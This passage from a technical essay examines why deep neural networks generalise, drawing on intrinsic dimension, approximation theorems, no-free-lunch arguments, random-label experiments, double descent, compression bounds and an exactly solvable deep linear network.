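| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 10⁷ to 10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 10¹³ to 10²⁶ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

For CIFAR-10, the number of training images required falls from 10³⁰⁷² to between 10¹³ and 10²⁶. That removes almost all of the curse of dimensionality, but the requirement is still at least 200 million times the 50,000 images available.

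Ten points per axis is an arbitrary choice, so the calculation can instead start from the number of examples. In 13 dimensions, 50,000 examples are enough for a grid with about 2.3 points per axis, and in 26 dimensions, about 1.5. A grid that coarse can distinguish little more than high from low values of each variable. Yet the best test accuracy that Pope and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 is 99.37%. Low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't explain why the categories vary so regularly between such widely spaced examples, or why the trained network fills the gaps correctly.

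Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects how many examples a network needs. They used an image generator whose input is a list of 128 numbers, and limited the intrinsic dimension of its pictures by fixing most of those numbers at zero. They then trained the same type of network to tell two breeds of dog apart in the generated pictures. When more numbers were free to vary, the network needed more examples to reach a given test error. When they enlarged the pictures but kept the intrinsic dimension fixed, it needed about the same number. The trend was similar but less consistent with real photographs, and they concluded that intrinsic dimension isn't the only property of the data that matters.

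The experiment with generated pictures is good evidence that the data contribute to the success of networks, because the researchers controlled the dimension directly. The estimates for real photographs are less certain, because nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet or whether its images lie on a smooth surface at all. The researchers checked their method on generated pictures with at most ten free numbers, where the estimates came out close to ten, but photographs might violate the method's assumptions in ways that generated pictures don't. In the theory they cite, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two categories grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. That result isn't specific to neural networks.

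### Targets that escape the curse

Approximation theorists have a reply of their own, which is to ask about more special targets than "any continuous function". Andrew Barron gave the best-known answer in 1993. His theorem describes the target as a sum of waves, in which slow waves carry the broad trends and fast waves the fine detail. If f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω, let

B(f) = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω.

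B(f) is large when much of the function consists of fast waves. If B(f) is finite, then for every k there is a network with one hidden layer of k units whose mean squared error is at most C·B(f)²/k. The constant C depends on factors such as the size of the region, but not on the number of grid boxes.

Barron's bound requires 100 times as many units to cut the typical error to a tenth, whatever the number of inputs, while a lookup table with d inputs requires 10ᵈ times as many boxes. The difference comes from Barron's proof, which represents the target as an average over infinitely many hidden units and then samples k of them at random. The error of the sampled average depends on the number of units sampled and how much they vary, just as a poll's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Some sample must do at least as well as the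 average sample, so a good network with k units exists.

But B(f) may itself grow with the number of inputs, d. According to Zhao, it can grow as slowly as √d for a bell-shaped Gaussian function, so the number of units needed grows roughly in proportion to d. The bound is looser for targets that oscillate rapidly, because making a wave q times faster multiplies B by q and the bound on the squared error by q². The guarantee also covers only average error, so the network may be badly wrong on inputs that rarely occur.

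The exponential cost can also be avoided for some functions built from simpler ones. Suppose a target with eight inputs first combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It consists of seven functions with two inputs each. At ten points per axis, one table for the whole target needs 10⁸ entries, but seven small tables need only 700 in total. With 1,024 inputs, the single table needs 10¹⁰²⁴ entries and the small tables need 102,300. For the small tables to work, the functions must not magnify each other's errors too much. In 2017, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues showed that deep networks whose connections follow the target's tree structure can avoid the exponential cost, while the network size in the general guarantee for shallow networks still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

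Depth can help even when there is only one input. Zhao presents a construction by Matus Telgarsky that uses the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units can compute it. A network with 20 units in ten layers can apply it ten times in a row, producing a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one piece, so the same zigzag requires 1,023 units.

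These theorems come much closer to an explanation than universality does, but the explanation depends on the network matching the target. The tree-shaped network does well because the target combines neighbouring inputs first. If the target combined the first input with the last, that tree would lose its advantage. The theorems also don't show that the relation between photographs and their labels has a small B(f) or a tree structure. Researchers would have to establish that about the data, and the explanation would then depend as much on the data and the choice of architecture as on the network's power to approximate.

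Gerbelot and colleagues show that a target can be hard to learn even when a small network fits it exactly. They consider targets that fit exactly into a network with one hidden layer and only about log d units. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee better-than-chance predictions for all of these targets. This holds even without noise, and even if we train a much larger network or use a different method. The result is worst-case, so it is consistent with networks learning many targets easily. But it means that the existence of a small, accurate network can't by itself explain why training succeeds.

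Gerbelot and colleagues make the same point by comparing networks with computer programs. A network of size roughly T can represent anything that a program can compute in T steps, and in principle both can learn from a similar number of examples. Networks therefore have no special advantage over short programs in approximation or sample size. Their advantage is that their weights can change gradually, so training can follow a gradient, while nobody has a practical way to improve a program by small steps. Gerbelot and colleagues rule out networks' ability to approximate reality closely as the explanation for deep learning's success. They conclude that it depends on some other property of reality, which researchers have barely begun to identify.

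Zhao's July 2026 monograph separates the same three questions. The first is whether a family of networks can approximate any continuous function. The second is whether it can approximate a particular kind of target with few units, which the theorems of Barron, Poggio and Telgarsky address. The third is whether a training algorithm will find such a network from data, which belongs to the theory of optimisation and statistics. Newer results on width and depth have made the answer to the second question more precise but have not settled the third.

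### No free lunch and the choice of a model class

The no-free-lunch bound in the first section showed that any learning rule does little better than guessing on some source of data. The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved early versions in the 1990s, drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method makes no mistakes in one history, one in three, two in three and three in one. The average error is therefore exactly one half for every method, including perverse ones.

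Giving all eight histories equal weight in the average is a problem because it amounts to assuming that each breakfast is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. Earlier breakfasts then carry no information about later ones, so nobody can learn anything and all methods do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need it: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

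Sterkenburg and Grünwald then point out that many standard algorithms need a model class as well as data. To use least squares, for example, someone must first decide whether to fit a line or a cubic. The model class carries the assumptions about the problem, and we can justify the algorithm relative to that class. Cross-validation, for instance, chooses between models by testing them on examples held back from training. Wolpert sees it as no better justified than its opposite, which would keep the model that does worst on those examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that cross-validation is better because it provably does well relative to the models supplied.

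This reading also changes what we need to assume about the world. Hume held that all induction depends on the principle that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this principle without circularity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who reply that every inference needs some assumption, but that different inferences can rest on different ones. Someone who trains a digit classifier needs to assume something only about handwriting. That assumption needs support too, so the sceptic's problem remains, but people who know about handwriting can discuss whether the assumption is reasonable.

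Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, describes the guarantee that statistical learning theory gives. A class of functions is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably return a function whose expected error is within ε of the best in the class, whatever the source of the data. If every function in the class is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the method returns a poor function. Simpler classes need fewer examples, but they are more likely to leave out every good function. The theory therefore justifies choosing a simpler class only as far as our knowledge of the problem gives us reason to think that the class contains a good function.

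In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, Sterkenburg applies the idea to a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Gradient descent serves as the general rule, since it approximately minimises the training error. The architecture determines which functions the network can express, so it defines the model class. On this view, choices that the designers made about images of digits explain much of what the network learned.

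The account works less well for large modern networks. These guarantees depend on the capacity of the class, which we can measure by the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Networks that can fit even random labels on their training images belong to a class so large that we learn almost nothing about them from the guarantee. Sterkenburg acknowledges this difficulty in the 2024 paper. A natural extension is to count a preference among the members of the class as a further input. Bayesian methods already require such a preference, as prior probabilities that the user has to state. In a deep network, part of the preference is the implicit bias of training, which people usually don't state.

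### Interpolation in high dimensions

Pasquinelli and Joler describe networks as interpolating within the range of their training data. That range is obvious for three points on a line, but for images it needs a definition. A common way to define it is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiment that in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

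A simple model shows why. Suppose each point has 100 coordinates drawn independently from a standard bell curve. A typical new point then lies about 10 units from the centre. The training points' positions along the direction of the new point follow the same bell curve, so the furthest of 50,000 will usually reach only about 4 units. The new point lies well beyond all of them, and this happens in a different direction for nearly every new point. Real pixels depend on one another, so these figures don't apply exactly to images.

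The statement that networks interpolate is therefore false for raw images, if taken literally. This doesn't mean that networks cope well with things unlike their training data. Balestriero and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt that the hull definition is a good guide to generalisation. Under that definition, an ordinary new photograph of a cat and a photograph of something from an unfamiliar category both count as extrapolation, although networks usually handle only the first.

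Others had noticed the problem earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that, for data of high intrinsic dimension, even ordinary generalisation to new examples from the same source requires extrapolation. Curvature can have the same effect in two dimensions. If all the data lie on a circle, the hull of the training points is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and a new point on the circle falls outside the polygon even when it has close neighbours on both sides. Most people would call a prediction there interpolation. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds the case where there are more dimensions than observations. The hull is then a flat slice of the space, like a line segment in a room. A new point will almost never fall on it, which makes the test "ultimately useless".

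*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that the original study looked for the hull in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot examined the activity of the last hidden layer and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, to find the few variables behind that activity. Better models needed fewer variables. In the compressed space, most test examples lay inside the hull of the training examples, so the networks were interpolating by the original study's definition. But he found that being inside the hull didn't seem to be the relevant criterion.

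Low dimension alone accounts for some of this result, since a large sample in two or three dimensions surrounds nearly every new point. The result is also hard to use in support of the brute-force view, because the compressed space comes from the network's internal representations, which training produces. Interpolation may describe what the network does once training has arranged the images in that space, but we'd still need to explain how training arranged them.

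## Changing the data while the network stays the same

Approximation theory doesn't explain why training reaches one good fit and not another. Pasquinelli and Joler answer that the data come first. If so, the same network, trained the same way, should learn something different from altered data. Researchers have altered the data in two main ways, either by destroying the relation between the inputs and their labels or by keeping a few statistical properties of the inputs and erasing the rest.

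### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the best-known test of the first kind in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten categories, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "ship". The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could still learn them one by one, but they contained no pattern that would carry over to new photographs. Each network kept the same optimiser and settings when the labels changed. These are the results without any penalty on the weights or artificial variation of the images.

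| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
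| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The test accuracy of about 10% on random labels was inevitable, since nobody can predict a random label. Surprisingly, the networks learned the 50,000 random training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 categories, and its test accuracy was 0.11%.

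Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. They write that such networks capture the remaining signal while fitting the noisy part "using brute-force". They use the phrase more narrowly than Pasquinelli and Joler do, applying it only to the labels that follow no rule.

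A short proof in the paper shows how a network can fit any labels. We first reduce each image to a single number, a weighted sum of its pixels, and sort the images by that number. We then give each image its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that image's place in the order. The tenth unit has no effect on the first nine images, so we can set the output weights in order, each one correcting the output for its own image. For n examples with d numbers each, this takes 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. The construction amounts to a lookup table, and it gives no reason to expect sensible outputs for new images.

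### What the result rules out

The classical guarantees require a model class of limited capacity, so they don't cover networks that can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity also can't explain why the two runs of the small Inception differed, because the network's capacity was the same in both.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical account fails even if we count only the functions gradient descent can reach, which might be a small part of what the architecture can express. If the reachable class were small enough for the classical guarantee, the training error on random labels would have to be high, like the test error, but it was close to zero.

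Explicit penalties and other standard remedies against overfitting don't supply the missing explanation either. The small Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet, removing all such measures lowered accuracy more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give only 0.1%.

The data still matter. Only the labels changed between the two runs, so the difference in test accuracy must come from the relation between the labels and the photographs. Networks may also learn true labels differently from random ones. When Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights, their AlexNet failed to fit random labels but still fitted the true labels perfectly.

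Arpit and colleagues studied this difference in *A closer look at memorization in deep networks* (2017). According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), Arpit and colleagues found that two-layer networks tend to fit the same patterns during their first pass through the data. They conjectured that networks learn easy examples first. Random labels have no such shared patterns, so a network has to learn them largely one by one.

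### Double descent

According to statistics textbooks, a model with zero training error has usually overfitted. As the model class grows, the test error should fall to a minimum and then rise. The digit networks of Neyshabur and colleagues had already departed from this pattern when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a longer curve, known as double descent, in 2019. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Belkin's group observed this curve in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. The test error falls and rises as in the textbook account until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below the first minimum.

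A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that we fit 100 examples whose inputs follow independent bell curves and whose targets contain noise with a variance of 1. When several fits are perfect, we take the one with the smallest weights, as gradient descent from zero does. We can then calculate how much the noise adds to the average squared test error:

| Weights | Error added by the noise |
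|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights there is roughly one perfect fit, and it often needs very large weights to pass through every noisy point. With 1,000 weights there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over all of them. But choosing the smallest weights also shrinks the real signal. If the signal depends equally on all 1,000 inputs, this fit captures only about a tenth of it. Whether a larger model predicts better therefore depends partly on how the signal is distributed in the data.

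Wilson points out that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and the 2019 paper demonstrates it in models other than neural networks. Others doubt that the second descent is real. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the textbook curve returns for several kinds of model if we measure capacity by the effective number of parameters. This criticism doesn't cover deep networks.

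### The statistical reply

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson replies that statisticians already had such a measure. He argues that a soft preference for simple functions is enough to produce the same behaviour. His penalised polynomial of order 150 fits pure noise exactly but gives a reasonable curve when the data have a pattern. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is not a neural network, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

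The first section gave the bound behind this argument for any prior weights on the candidate functions. Wilson turns it into something we can calculate by giving more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. For a classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log 1/δ) / 2n].

Here n is the number of training examples, logarithms are natural, and C is the trained network's size in bits after compression by a method we chose before seeing the data.

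The small Inception has about 1.65 million weights, which take up 52.8 million bits at 32 bits each. If it fits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly and δ is 0.05, the formula limits its error to about 1,900%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. If someone could compress the network to 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, the limit would be 16.7%. Limits this low are achievable for real networks. Wilson cites one of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, that Lotfi and colleagues calculated in 2022 for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. They used a more refined method, so the two figures are close only by coincidence.

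The refinement is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a range of weight settings. If many nearby settings predict equally well, we don't need to specify exactly which one we have, and this saves bits.

If the labels are random, each one carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the photographs and a network that fits these labels could recover all of them, so the network's compressed file can't usually be shorter than that. At that length, the formula limits the error to 107%. The bound therefore gives a useful guarantee for a compressible network trained on true labels, but none for a network that has learned random ones. Capacity measures can't distinguish the two cases, because they apply to the whole class of functions.

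Wilson's reply rebuts the charge that statistical theory cannot describe these results, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object to it as an explanation. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a class to good generalisation whatever the source of the data. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. A compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the task. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states a similar condition, that the learner's bias must align with the data.

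Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the less simple of two solutions had the lower test error. They measured simplicity by the norm, the overall size of the weights, with a smaller norm counting as simpler. They fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a linear method that picks the solution with the smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

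The bound is compatible with the objection, because it holds whether or not we know why the network was compressible. It leaves open why a short rule connects photographs to their labels, which is a question about the data, and why training finds a network that uses such a rule. Wilson doubts that the optimiser's own bias is needed to find such a network, partly because researchers have sampled weights at random and found networks that generalise.

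### Fitting a model or teaching a student

Wilson defends statistics as a description of how networks generalise. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that statistical terms misdescribe the process. He grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning are nearly identical to those of fitting a statistical model. But he thinks training is more like teaching mathematics to a student, who learns a skill from exercises and can use it elsewhere.

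Barak lists several ways in which fitting a classical statistical model differs from teaching a student. Mixing data from two sources makes the model harder to fit, while a student who practises both algebra and calculus usually benefits. Additional data also helps a classical model less and less. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, reaching 95% accuracy takes four times as many examples as reaching 90%. Students, however, sometimes improve suddenly when a concept becomes clear. Barak finds that networks learn more like students when they train on unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a hidden part of the input. These networks tend to improve with more varied data, and what they learn is useful for many later tasks.

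His best evidence concerns internal representations. He and his colleagues joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the late layers of one trained with labels, and the combined network lost little accuracy. The two networks had minimised very different losses, so fitting one particular set of targets doesn't explain why their layers were compatible.

Other parts of Barak's argument are weaker. He doesn't define "skill", and some of the sudden improvements he cites come from comparing only three model sizes. He limits his criticism to the classical statistics found in textbooks and says many statisticians have moved beyond it, so his disagreement with Wilson is smaller than it seems. Wilson's bound concerns error on new examples from the same source, whereas Barak is mainly interested in representations that carry over to other tasks.

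### Training on part of the statistics

Random labels destroy the whole relation between images and categories. Researchers can instead remove properties of the data selectively to find out which ones matter, and when. The simplest statistic of a set of images is the mean brightness of each pixel. The covariance of two pixels measures how much their brightness varies together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels.

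Suppose an image has three pixels, each +1 or −1. In one category their product is always +1, and in the other it is always −1. If all the allowed combinations are equally common, every pixel has a mean of zero in both categories and no two pixels are correlated. A learner that used only means and covariances could do no better than guess, but one that used all three pixels together could classify every image correctly.

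Refinetti and colleagues built "clones" of the CIFAR-10 photo dataset that preserve some of its statistics. The crudest of the three main clones consists of artificial images drawn from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per category, with the same means and covariances as the real photographs but no further structure. The other two come from image generators that also capture higher-order statistics, one more accurately than the other. The researchers trained copies of an 18-layer network with the same starting weights on each clone and on the real photographs, then tested them all on real photographs.

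The network trained on the Gaussian clone matched the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps, and the networks trained on the two more realistic clones did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This suggests that the network relies first on means and covariances and only later on finer structure. Other architectures, including a transformer, followed a similar order. So did a network already trained on ImageNet, which is evidence that the order does not come merely from random starting weights.

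Refinetti and colleagues worked out the reason exactly for a single artificial neuron that separates two categories. Its weights first point along the difference between the categories' means, then turn to reflect the covariances and finally fourth-order statistics. The boundary between the categories remains a straight line throughout, so a model can use more complex statistics without learning a more complex function.

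Even the longest match with a clone covers only the early part of a full training run, which lasted about 78,000 steps. No distribution can have a chosen third-order structure and no higher-order structure, so the researchers had to use image generators for the clones after the Gaussian one. They can't say exactly which higher-order statistics each generator preserved.

### Testing on altered images and text

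Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real data and using altered data only for testing. They reasoned that if a network relies on means and covariances, giving the images of one category the means and covariances of another should change the network's answer, and removing all higher-order structure should do little harm.

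In one experiment, researchers edited CIFAR-10 images to match the means and covariances of a different category. If the edits had no effect, the networks would have chosen the new category far less than 10% of the time. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network chose it more than 40% of the time. Early in training, networks also correctly classified artificial images that matched only the low-order statistics of a category and looked nothing like it to a person. For some datasets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on images whose pixels were drawn independently than on real images. Later in training, the networks lost much of this sensitivity, and their accuracy on altered images often fell below chance.

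In text, the frequency of each token (a word or part of a word) corresponds to a mean, and the frequency of each pair of tokens corresponds to a covariance. Belrose and colleagues proved that this correspondence is exact. They then generated nonsense text from the frequencies in the training data of Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The models' loss reached its first low point earlier on text that preserved only single-token frequencies than on text that preserved pair frequencies. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions became more specific to real language.

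After that, the losses fell again. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the current input without changing any weights. As evidence, they cite that models from late in training predicted the nonsense better the more of it they had read. They call this fall, rise and fall "double descent" too, but here the curve is plotted against training time instead of model size.

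*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar order in networks that learn to remove noise from images. These networks have no category labels to predict, so the order doesn't depend on classification.

### When altered data change the difficulty

Altering the data usually also changes how hard the task is, which can make such tests misleading. For example, the fall from 85.75% to 9.78% in the random-label experiment doesn't measure how much of the network's ability comes from the data, because any learner would fall to about 10%, whatever its architecture contributed.

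Learning speed can also mislead about how much structure the data has. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, the networks began to fit the labels sooner than they had fitted random labels on real photographs, even though noise has no more structure than photographs. They suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, so a network can more easily give each one its own label.

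How much harder an alteration makes the task also depends on the network. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way. For a fully connected network with independent random starting weights, the order of the pixels doesn't matter, so the task is exactly as hard as before. But a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the shuffle moves those pixels apart. If its accuracy fell, we couldn't attribute the fall to the data alone, because the shuffled images contain the same information as the originals.

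Clones raise the same problem. A network trained on a clone might stop matching one trained on the original data because the clone lacks some statistic, or because the clone is easier and leaves the network little more to learn. In one of Refinetti and colleagues' experiments, a simple two-layer network was more accurate on real photographs after training on the Gaussian clone than on one of the more realistic clones. They suggest that exact means and covariances helped this network more than the generator's higher-order statistics did.

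Belrose and colleagues avoid this problem because their training data never change. But their test images are unlike anything the networks saw in training, so the late fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. The networks may have stopped relying on low-order statistics, or they may only have started responding unpredictably to strange images. The editing experiment is more convincing on this point, because an edited picture of a dog can still look like a dog to a person.

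### How much comes from the data

The claim that structure comes from the data is partly right. If images and labels are unrelated, a network has nothing to generalise. The statistics of the images also shape what it uses early in training. Changing the data can even determine whether an ability appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who trained transformers on artificial sequences. In-context learning emerged only when items appeared in bursts and the data included many rare categories. According to the same review, researchers seldom make such controlled changes at realistic scale because of the cost.

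Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that datasets may contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect and classify the examples. This supports a modest version of Pasquinelli and Joler's claim about data and labour, though it applies less well to text that developers simply gather from the internet.

What a network learns also depends on its architecture and training method. In the random-label study, the small Inception and the fully connected network with three hidden layers had similar numbers of weights and learned the same photographs perfectly, but the Inception reached a test accuracy of 85.75% and the fully connected network only 52.39%. Their initial step sizes also differed, but the architecture is the most likely reason for a gap of 33 percentage points. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses a variant of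 gradient descent that seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Transformers trained with this variant learn the different directions of variation in the data more evenly than those trained with ordinary gradient descent.

It is also unclear why networks learn low-order statistics first, since the data contain statistics of every order from the start. Networks may be biased toward simple patterns. *Position* (2026) raises another possibility, that they are biased toward frequent patterns and that, in nature or in the data we collect, frequent patterns tend to be simple.

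*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of sequences. In some, each symbol depended on the one before it, and in others on the three before it. The transformers reliably learned the simpler rule even when it governed only a small part of the mixture, while the more complex rule took longer to learn as the mixture became more unbalanced. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a preference for simplicity or how often each context recurs in the data. With ten symbols, for example, there are 10 possible contexts of length one and 1,000 of length three. Even if the simpler sequences made up only a tenth of the data, each of their contexts would recur about 11 times as often as a context in the others.

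## How associations form over time in a network that can be solved exactly

Nobody can solve the equations that describe the training of a realistic network, so it is usually hard to find out why the network learns some statistics of its data before others. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network simple enough to solve. It learns which properties belong to which items, and a formula gives the strength of each association at every moment of training. They wanted to explain how children acquire concepts, but the formula also lets us separate the effects of the data on the associations from the effects of training.

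### The network and its equations

A deep linear network has more than one layer of weights but no non-linear step. In this one, the input x identifies an item, such as a canary. The weights W₁ turn x into the activity of a hidden layer. The weights W₂ turn that activity into the output, W₂W₁x, which contains a score for each property, such as flying.

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so a network with a single layer of weights, Wₛ = W₂W₁, computes exactly the same scores. The hidden layer doesn't expand the range of functions the network can approximate, so any difference in how the two networks learn can't be due to one being able to represent more than the other.

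Training lowers the squared error by gradient descent. If the steps are small enough, the weights barely change during one pass through the examples, so they respond only to averages over all the examples. One average, Σ_yx, records how strongly each property goes with each input. The other, Σ_x, records how the inputs correlate with one another. The weights then follow two equations:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)

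τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is a time constant that grows as the step size shrinks. The term in brackets is the part of the correlations that the network has not yet captured. Each equation multiplies this term by the weights of the other layer, so neither layer can learn quickly while the other layer's weights are small. The equation for a single-layer network, τ dWₛ/dt = Σ_yx − WₛΣ_x, has no such factor.

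Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, which removes Σ_x from the equations. They then apply the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns:

Σ_yx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. The list v gives every item a position, the list u gives every property a weight, and the singular value s measures the pattern's strength. One mode might link animals with moving and plants with having roots.

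If the starting weights are small, each mode develops almost independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode with singular value s has reached in the deep network, and b its strength in the single-layer network. Then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a) and τ db/dt = s − b.

In the single-layer network, only the remaining gap matters, so progress is fastest at the start. In the deep network, growth is also proportional to the strength that the mode already has. It is very slow at first, speeds up until the mode is half learned, and then slows down again. The result is an S-shaped curve,

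a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. The single-layer network starting from zero follows b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) instead.

Suppose a mode starts at a small strength ε, and we count it as learned when it comes within ε of s. This takes about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

in the deep network and τ ln(s/ε) in the single-layer one. The division by s makes the deep network learn strong modes much earlier than weak ones.

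### Four items and seven properties

The formulas can be illustrated with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with 16 hidden units on this table of items and properties, multiplied by a constant, and the learning curves matched their formula.

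We can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. The two animals share two, as do the two plants, and an animal and a plant share one. The pattern that treats all four items alike has a squared singular value of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the pattern that contrasts animals with plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose, it is 3 − 2 = 1. With ε = 0.01, the learning times are as follows.

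| Mode | Singular value | Deep network | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

All modes in the single-layer network reach the same fraction of their final strength at the same time, 63% after τ and 95% after 3τ. The network seems to learn the strongest mode last only because that mode has to grow more to come within 0.01 of its final strength.

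The deep network learns the modes in order of strength. If it finished each one before the next began, its scores for the canary would pass through three stages:

| After learning | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items have in common | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
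| Canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are averages. The score for "canary swims" starts at 0. The network first treats the canary like any other item, and one item in four swims, so the score rises to 0.25. Once the network separates animals from plants, the score rises to 0.5, because one animal in two swims. It falls back to 0 only when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. Training therefore creates a false association and later removes it, although no example showed a swimming canary.

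In practice, the modes overlap, which makes the false association weaker. With a starting strength of 0.01, the formula gives a peak of about 0.30 at 1.8τ. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the modes are further apart and the peak is about 0.43. The peak approaches 0.5 only as the starting strength approaches zero. In the single-layer network, the score for "canary swims" stays at zero throughout training because the contributions of the modes cancel.

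The false association appears even though gradient descent never increases the total error. The table contains 12 ones, so the total squared error is about 12 at the start. It falls to 5 after the network learns what the items have in common, to 2 after it separates animals from plants, and finally to 0. Along the way, the error on "canary swims" rises from 0 to 0.25. This error rises because treating the two animals alike improves many other scores at once.

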